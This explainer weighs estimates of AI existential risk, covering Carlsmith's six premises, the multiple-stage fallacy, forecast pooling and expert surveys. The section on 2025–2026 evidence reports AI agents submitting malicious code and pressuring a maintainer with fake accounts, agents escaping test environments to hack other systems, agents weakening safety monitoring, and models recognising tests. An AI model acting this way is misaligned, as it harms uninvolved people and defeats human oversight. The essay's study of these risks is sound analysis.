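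### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people think the method makes catastrophe look too unlikely. In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person splits an event into enough stages to make its probability look tiny. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time of the post, Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

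According to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way usually fail to imagine how much they would have changed their minds if the early stages had happened. They also overlook other routes to the same result and avoid high figures such as 95% because these sound overconfident.

Soares applies the last point to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own credences came to 77% with a three-premise version of the argument but only 69% with all six, although adding steps shouldn't change how likely the conclusion is. Carlsmith's own three-premise version also gives about 5%, but he had tried to make his figures consistent, so the match is only a weak check.

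Failing to update can make the estimated probability of disaster much too low. Suppose the world's institutions are either competent or careless, with equal probability, and that a disaster needs three safeguards to fail. Each fails with probability 20% if institutions are competent and 80% if they are careless. Each safeguard considered separately has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these chances gives a 12.5% chance of disaster. But once the first has failed, institutions are probably careless, so the chance that the second fails is 68%. If that fails too, the third has a 76% chance of failing. The true probability of disaster is therefore 26%, more than twice the first estimate.

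Carlsmith accepts that some of his premises may be connected in this way. In reply to Soares, he said he had been considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because a world that had already let AI do a trillion dollars of damage would be more likely to lose control altogether. But he doubts that all the premises are connected, since the technical difficulty of alignment has little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives.

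None of this makes multiplication a fallacy. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

so anyone whose conditional credences are right will get the right answer, however many steps there are. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds that cryonics will work Yudkowsky had called a ridiculous case of the fallacy, replied that he had used conditional probabilities all along. (Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later.) Kaufman also wanted to see how the method had performed in more cases before anyone labelled it a fallacy, which is a fair request. Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a 2% probability do sometimes happen. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, commented that the best forecasters there used the method all the time.

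Carlsmith's main defence is that some predictions do require many things to happen. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Someone who judged this story as a whole might be impressed by its detail and miss how unlikely it is. He thinks a good decomposition should have as many premises as the argument has separate conditions, and that any underlying factor that drives several of them should also be a premise. In the safeguards example, the first premise should have been that institutions are careless.

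It also helps to estimate the overall probability directly and compare it with the product of the premises. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked about all six premises together. This doesn't prove a mistake, since medians don't have to multiply to the median for the whole, but a five-fold gap is a good reason to quote both figures.

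### Other routes to disaster and the conditions for survival

Carlsmith says his 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, since it covers only those in which all six premises are true. It leaves out cases where, for example, a company releases a dangerous system by accident, or researchers build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. He doesn't think they account for most of the danger, because almost any scenario in which AI takes over involves enormous damage and a lasting loss of human power.

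Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which no AI system seeks power. An obedient system could help a dictator take permanent control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions until some shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. A complete estimate would add the probabilities of all these routes and subtract any overlap. One reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave a 30% probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true and a 35–40% probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

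A related complaint is that Carlsmith lists conditions for catastrophe when he should list conditions for survival. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his model conjunctive because all six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to occur. Soares prefers a disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions would be enough to cause catastrophe. In his illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival only 22.5%.

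Carlsmith answers that survival doesn't require all three. We might get lucky even with only ten years to prepare, or a careless research community might solve an easy problem. If, for illustration, humanity still has a 40% chance when at least one condition fails, the chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 54%. So Soares's list has the same weakness as Carlsmith's, since each leaves out other routes to its result and makes that result look less likely than it is. Writing out both lists seems a better check than choosing between them.

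Lifland makes a more concrete case about what survival requires. One careful company building a safe system isn't enough if others can still build dangerous ones. If twenty developers each had an independent 3% chance of deploying a system that took over, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did. Readers could easily miss this if they imagine a single developer when judging the fourth and fifth premises.

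Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, organise their whole analysis around the ways humanity could survive. They begin with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false, which gives them four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
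- Cultural plateau: people stop it, for instance by banning the research.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
- Oversight: some systems would destroy us, but we reliably detect and disable them.

Each story is like a layer of protection, and doom requires all four to fail:

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given 1, 2 and 3 failed)

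If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, P(doom) is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has an 80% chance, it is below 0.2%. Although the approach starts from survival, the arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's, because doom still requires several things to go wrong. Anyone who gives four layers probabilities near 50% will get a P(doom) near 1 in 16, so the multiple-stage objection applies here too.

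This approach does change what a person has to defend. According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), debates about AI usually start by assuming that humanity will survive and then consider how it might not, whereas this approach starts by assuming destruction and asks what would prevent it. An optimist then has to say which layer of protection will work. The approach also covers a much longer period than Carlsmith's. Replying to a critic, Cappelen and colleagues say they are considering alignment failures over thousands of years, so a ban that lasted until 2070 and then collapsed would count as a success for Carlsmith's purposes but not for theirs. Someone could consistently accept 5% on Carlsmith's question and a much higher figure on theirs.

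The four stories also suggest different uses for money. No policy can create a scientific obstacle, but governments could agree on a ban, and researchers could work on alignment or on detecting dangerous systems. A donor who thinks a technical plateau is the only likely way to survive has little reason to pay for either kind of research, however high their p(doom) is.

### What evidence from 2025 and 2026 changes

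The first premise has gained the most support. Carlsmith's list of powerful abilities includes scientific research and engineering. AI systems now plan and carry out long tasks in both, so Wallace's 10% estimate is no longer tenable. The incentives in the second premise are just as visible. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

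Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other 2021 credences unchanged raises his product from 5.1% to 9.9%, and the superforecasters' from about 0.2% to about 0.3%. So rapid progress in AI can at most double Carlsmith's original estimate unless it also changes what we think about alignment or control. The third, fourth and fifth premises therefore matter much more now.

The usual argument for the third and fourth premises relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough. Money would help most of us get what we want, yet few of us would rob a bank even if we could get away with it, because we also care about other people and the law. The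 argument works only if AI agents want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that is no reason to expect it to take over the world.

Thorstad thinks the standard examples of misaligned AI show only the milder kind of misalignment. In one, an agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. These were simple systems, while language models understand a good deal about morality. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. Thorstad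 also argues that theorems about power-seeking, such as those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, don't show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Turner's model implies that most goals favour keeping one's options open, which is far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

A model's answers about an imaginary case may not predict what it will do in a real one. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a cybersecurity test from July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model did not attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This result seriously weakens the evidence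 from GPT-4o's refusal.

The incident is much weaker evidence for catastrophe. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, it reported no harm, and newer Claude models attacked less often. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this kind of awareness, a system's knowledge of whether it is in training or in use, as a separate condition of the power-seeking argument. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two more worrying cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Such incidents make it harder to justify giving the third premise a probability as low as 0.1%. However, they fall far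 short of a trillion dollars of damage, and none shows an AI system trying to take power from humanity.

A mathematical result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives more support to the third premise. The paper models a designer who can't state exactly what they want, so they give an AI an approximate objective. The objective is fixed and scores only outcomes, not how the AI brings them about. An AI that acts at random is useless but safe, much as an untrained robot falls over. A very capable AI searches a vast range of strategies for whatever scores highest, which may be something the designer would hate.

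Marklund and colleagues count an AI's performance as catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold lies between the result of acting at random and the much worse result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. They prove that, under their conditions, a designer who doesn't limit the AI's abilities can avoid catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what they want. This holds whether programmers write the objective by hand or the AI learns it from human feedback. With the right limit on its abilities, the AI is useful as well as safe.

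The theorem and Thorstad's argument can both be right. Thorstad is thinking of an agent whose many concerns limit one another, while the theorem assumes an agent that maximises a single fixed score. The theorem would be most relevant to the third premise if advanced AI systems behaved like such maximisers, and much less relevant if developers kept revising the systems' objectives or trained them to imitate acceptable human actions. Thorstad shows that a popular argument for catastrophe is incomplete, which is a reason to lower one's credence in it, but not enough to justify the tiny figure in the 2021 review.

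The best evidence on the fifth premise is how institutions respond to the smaller failures that have already happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies, perhaps that month. This is the kind of corrective response Carlsmith hoped for, but nobody yet knows whether it will make later systems safer. An investigation that changed how companies test their agents would be a reason to lower the fifth credence, while repeated incidents of the same kind afterward would be a reason to raise it.

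New incidents can provide little evidence about the sixth premise, because it concerns the value of a future that humans no longer control. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would give AI systems good values. If you program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it try to win. In his review, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave this premise only 50%, because he thought AI systems that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and possibly better ones. Anyone who accepts that estimate can't assign more than 50% to the whole argument, even if they are certain of the first five premises.

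## Averaging uncertain and conflicting estimates

People who assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises reached overall estimates from one in five million to 77%. To act on all of these opinions, we have to combine them into a single number, and the common methods give very different results. The seven overall estimates in the table of reviewers have an arithmetic mean of about 22% and a median of 2%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.6%. Leaving out Thorstad's very low estimate raises the arithmetic mean only to 25%, but it raises the geometric mean of odds to 9.5%.

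### Pooling 10% and 0.1%

Statisticians call this kind of combination pooling. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and we have no reason to trust one more than the other. The two main methods are:

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

Geometric mean of odds = √(o₁ × o₂), where o = p / (1 − p)

The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%. To take the geometric mean of the odds instead, we convert 10% to odds of 1 to 9 and 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%.

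The arithmetic mean is right if one forecaster has the correct model and we have no idea which. Forecasts of 10% and 0.1% then each have a half chance of being right, which makes the probability 5.05%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the geometric mean of odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean gives every event one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, so the three add up to only about 97%. We can scale the figures up to total 100%, but then the answer for the first event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

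The geometric method gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If the second forecaster says one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the pooled figure falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, while the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%. This is useful if the forecaster has strong reasons for being so sure. In an example from the comments on the LessWrong post, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would justify buying many tickets.

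But the geometric mean can fail just as badly. If one surveyor gives a holiday flat a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in ten trillion, the geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, yet nobody should sleep there. The second surveyor has probably reported the result of a calculation without allowing for the chance that it is wrong.

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on shared new evidence before or after we pool their estimates. Suppose both forecasters learn something that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. Their estimates rise to 52.6% and 1.0%, which pool to 9.5%. We get the same 9.5% if we pool first and then multiply the pooled odds by ten. The arithmetic mean gives 27% if the forecasters update before we average and 35% if we average first. Neyman and Roughgarden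 (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, note that logarithmic pooling, the general form of the geometric method, has this property and linear pooling lacks it. *Support for Geometric Pooling* cites a related proof that, for experts who start from the same beliefs, an average with fixed weights can't in general match what an observer using Bayes' rule would conclude from their reports.

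I don't find this decisive, because the weights don't have to stay fixed. The pessimist gave this evidence a higher probability than the optimist did, so it should make us trust the pessimist more. If we shift the weights from 50:50 to about 65:35 in the pessimist's favor, as Bayes' rule requires, we get 35% whether we average before or after updating.

Neither method is right when each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, set out the conditions under which each pooling rule gives the correct probability. If two forecasters started from the same prior probability and then saw independent evidence, the rule is

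pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ / prior odds

Suppose two forecasters start from the same probability, and after seeing different evidence the first says 10% and the second says 0.1%. If they started at 10%, the first has learned nothing and we should adopt the second's 0.1%, while if they started at 0.1%, the second has learned nothing and we should adopt the first's 10%. If they started at 1%, their evidence roughly cancels out and the answer is about 1.1%. The same two forecasts can therefore justify very different conclusions, and a formula that uses only the forecasts cannot determine which is right. The geometric mean of the odds is exactly right in some special cases, for example if both forecasters started at 50%, had independent evidence and each counted their own evidence twice.

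People who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments and seen the same systems, so multiplying their odds would count much of the evidence more than once. They disagree mainly about which picture of the future is correct. This is closer to the case where the arithmetic mean is right, though a forecaster who has already taken everyone else's views into account is harder to classify.

The geometric mean has a slightly better record on questions that have been resolved. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared the methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A forum user repeated the comparison on 847 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and got a Brier score of 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. (The Brier score is the average squared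 gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.) But Neyman and Roughgarden point out that this measure gives nearly the same score to forecasts of 1% and 0.1%. A method can therefore score well even if it estimates small probabilities of disaster poorly.

The weights given to forecasts can matter as much as the formula used to combine them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined pairs of AI forecasters by taking a weighted sum of their probabilities, with weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest single forecaster. Nobody can learn such weights for existential catastrophe, since no forecaster has a record of predicting one.

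### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates (2022), is the best-known attempt to lower the estimate by treating uncertainty differently. Bates, who comes from health economics, surveyed 42 readers of online AI risk forums, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be invented, they gave probabilities for six premises adapted from Carlsmith's. The typical answers ranged from 97% that there would be strong incentives to use AGI to 57% that its power would grow until humanity was permanently disempowered. Multiplying the typical answers for all six premises gave 18.7%. When asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, the same people typically said 23.2%.

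Bates then took a method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations, even though the galaxy has so many stars. Scientists usually estimate how many civilisations to expect by multiplying a series of factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins, using a single best guess for each.

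Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how single estimates of uncertain factors can mislead. The chance that a star has intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, many draws contain a few very small factors, and 21% of the simulated galaxies have no intelligent life.

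They also drew each factor at random from published estimates. The resulting numbers of civilisations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below one.

Bates did the same with the survey. In each of 5,000 simulations, Bates picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the results were below 3%, so Bates claims that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is that low. About 5% of the results were above 50%. Pooling all 5,000 results by the geometric mean of odds gave Bates's main estimate of 1.6%.

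The results cluster at the low end because one low answer can shrink a product by a much larger factor than one high answer can raise it. Six premises at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If we lower one of them to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, but raising one to 100% only lifts it to 7.8%.

The essay won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for work that might change the grant-maker's views on AI. Announcing the winners, Jason Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the entries.

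### What the commenters objected to

Several readers replied that 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe, even if everything else in the essay is right. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total. The arithmetic mean of the simulations was 9.65%, about six times the headline figure.

One commenter also noticed that this mean can be calculated without a simulation. When the premises are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, and multiplying the arithmetic mean answers to the six questions gives 9.7%. Uncertainty about each premise therefore doesn't reduce the mean. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of averages. Bates first used the geometric mean of odds to find the typical answer to each question, which gave a high product because most answers were high.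 Bates then used it to average the simulated products, which gave a low result because most of those products were low.

The Fermi paradox is different, because Sandberg and colleagues were asking how likely it is that nobody is out there. In their toy example, including the uncertainty changes the chance that no stars have intelligent life, but the expected number of such stars is 100 either way. For AI, we want the probability of one catastrophe on one planet, which is the mean risk.

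Another objection is that the simulation treats each person's answers as unrelated. A commenter imagined two respondents, one who gives 10% to each of the six premises and one who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we shuffle their answers, most simulated people give 10% to some premises and 99% to others, which neither respondent did, and the mean drops to 2.6%.

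Bates accepted that this was the strongest argument against the method, but replied that the correlations in the survey were modest. Keeping each person's answers together still made a difference:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's six answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The shuffling might be justified if the correlations came only from temperament, with pessimistic people giving pessimistic answers to every question. It is a mistake if the correlations reflect a real connection, for example if people in worlds where alignment is hard also can't contain the AI systems they build.

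The headline figure also depends heavily on a few low answers. When a commenter suggested removing outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is less vulnerable to these objections than the 1.6% figure, but it treats disagreement between people as if it were a spread of possible worlds. The survey would have recorded the same 50% from someone who thinks our survival depends on something like a coin toss and from someone who is unsure whether alignment is very easy or almost impossible. Only the second believes that we live in either a safe world or a dangerous one, and that we could find out which.

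### The number a decision needs

Suppose there really are two possibilities. There is an 80% chance that alignment is easy and the risk of extinction is 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it is hard and the risk is 30%. The median risk is 0.1%. The mean is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.08%

To see why we should act on the mean, imagine 1,000 planets like ours, of which 800 face the low risk and 200 the high one. About 61 will be destroyed, nearly all of them high-risk. If you can't tell which kind of planet you live on, the chance that yours will be destroyed is about 6%. With eight billion people, that is 486 million expected deaths, while the median implies only eight million. The geometric mean of odds, at 0.34%, is nearly as misleading.

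For the same reason, the arithmetic mean is the better way to pool forecasts, at least when we are unsure which forecaster is right. In an expected-utility calculation, the gap between 10% and 1% matters ten times as much as the gap between 1% and 0.1%, but geometric pooling treats the two gaps as about equal.

Most of the benefit of a precaution can therefore come from the less likely world. Removing all the risk in the easy world would lower the overall probability of extinction by 0.08 percentage points, while removing 2% of the risk in the hard world would lower it by 0.12 points. A donor who thinks alignment is probably easy may still do best to fund work that would help only if alignment is hard.

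The mean and the median also differ in real surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A government doesn't have to adopt 16.2%, because the argument for the mean applies to the decision-maker's own credences. If the decision-maker doubts that the people who answered 90% had thought about it carefully, it can give them less weight before averaging.

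Analysts often use the median to avoid making such judgments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the median of the experts' first estimates to limit the effect of outliers, then has the experts discuss their reasons and revise. The median is a sensible first step, but as a final answer it can hide the disagreement that matters most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

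Using the mean risk works for a single choice about a single danger, but it gives the wrong answer when the danger recurs every year. Suppose an institution's annual chance of collapse is either 10% or 0.1%, with equal probability. It should last about 10 years in the first case and 1,000 in the second, for an average of 505 years. Using the mean risk of 5.05% a year would give only about 20 years. Likewise, in Thorstad's model, where the value of the future depends on 1/r, someone who is unsure of the risk r should calculate that value for each possible r and average the results. Survival also provides evidence about the risk. If the institution is still standing after 30 years, the probability that the 10% figure was right falls from 50% to about 4%.

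### Finding out before acting

Bates compares the position to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one electrician, Smith, did terrible work. A house that Smith wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other has a 1% chance. Before you know who did the wiring, you might put the risk at 10% and buy expensive insurance. But no house in the neighbourhood has a 10% risk, so you should first find out who wired yours. If Smith did, you should sell it or replace the wiring, and if not, you can save most of the cost of the insurance.

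The value of that knowledge depends on the spread of possible risks. Suppose we could release an AI system that would save 400 million lives if all went well but might kill everyone. Nobody could recall it after its release. The risk is either 0.1% or 30%, with the same probabilities as before. The table gives the expected gain or loss in millions of lives.

| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 30% | Overall |
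|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +392 | −2,120 | −111 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find out, then decide | +392 | 0 | +313 |

Releasing the system now is worse than never releasing it. But if we could first find out which world we were in, we would release it only in the safe one, and the expected gain would be 313 million lives. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and it is the most we should give up, in research costs and lives lost to delay, to get the answer. Someone who used the median risk of 0.1% would release the system at once and see no reason to investigate.

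A real test would make mistakes. If it passed 90% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones, it would be worth about 240 million lives. If it passed half of the dangerous ones, perhaps because they behaved well whenever they recognised a test, its value would fall to 70 million lives. If it passed 70% of them, it would be worth nothing, because we would do better not to release even a system that passed.

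Bates recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and says the most informative question is how hard alignment will be. The case for this is strong when the alternative is irreversible, such as releasing a system nobody can recall or giving up AI permanently. It is much weaker for cheap precautions. A safety institute that removed 1% of whatever risk there is would save 80,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 0.1% and 24 million if it is 30%. At any ordinary budget, the institute is worth funding either way, so there is no reason to wait for the answer.

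## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI extinction

Even a careful average of estimates depends on whose estimates we collect and how we ask for them. Researchers have asked superforecasters, the public, thousands of AI scientists and, most recently, AI systems to estimate the probability of AI extinction. The medians range from one in 30 million to 25%, and changes in the wording of the question account for some of the widest gaps.

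### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, ran the largest survey in October 2023. It reached about 18,500 researchers by email, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Some participants answered a general question about the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was the 5% mentioned in the previous section. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

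The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The survey's dates have a similar problem. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the researchers expected AI to match humans at all tasks by 2047 but not to automate all human labour until 2116, and concludes that they weren't thinking carefully. Employers take time to adopt new machines, which could justify a gap of a few years but hardly one of 69 years.

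Neither extinction question had a deadline, so AI Impacts gave some participants a version limited to the next 100 years. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

I think the survey is better evidence of what AI researchers take seriously than of how likely extinction is. Half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or more, so they don't find the idea absurd. But people who do find it absurd may be less inclined to answer.

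### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys give respondents little incentive to think hard. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this with a tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not reward a correct prediction of extinction after the event, so they paid participants for accurately predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

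The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
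| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

With eight billion people alive, the experts' median of 3% implies 240 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% implies 30 million. Despite this eightfold difference, a cheap measure that removed even a thousandth of the risk would be worth taking on either estimate. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

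Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument in the tournament, neither side had materially moved the other's views, despite the rewards for doing so. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime, and another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated questions. So the result doesn't prove that good arguments can't change people's minds about AI.

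The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Groups who work on the problem give even higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 respondents to a survey for the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

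Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement probably comes from different views of how fragile the world is in general. Those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether that skill is an early sign of reliable long-range judgment. It may be, but people can also guess others' views well because their own are typical.

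### Concerned and sceptical forecasters compare notes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, which had 22 participants, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields and put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters and put it at 0.12%.

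The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

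The two groups' forecasts were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Most of the sceptics therefore thought AI could do harm but expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond, so the groups disagreed about timing and causes. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern in their podcast interviews and note that the collaboration needed months of meetings to reveal it.

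### The estimates of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026 the panel considered the same kind of AI catastrophe as the tournament, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

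In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI systems for forecasts too. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
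| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The panel consists of different people and is ten times as large, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so even a 5% probability means at least 40 million expected deaths.

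The difference between the panel's estimates for slow and rapid progress is more useful than its overall estimate. Based on the panel's figures, someone who now expects rapid progress should raise their estimate from 5% to 10%. Treating Carlsmith's first two premises as certain similarly doubled his estimate.

The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters are therefore not sceptical about AI accidents in general. Some forecasters argued that such accidents would prompt governments to act before anything worse could happen. Whether people learn from near misses in this way is also the dispute over Carlsmith's fifth premise.

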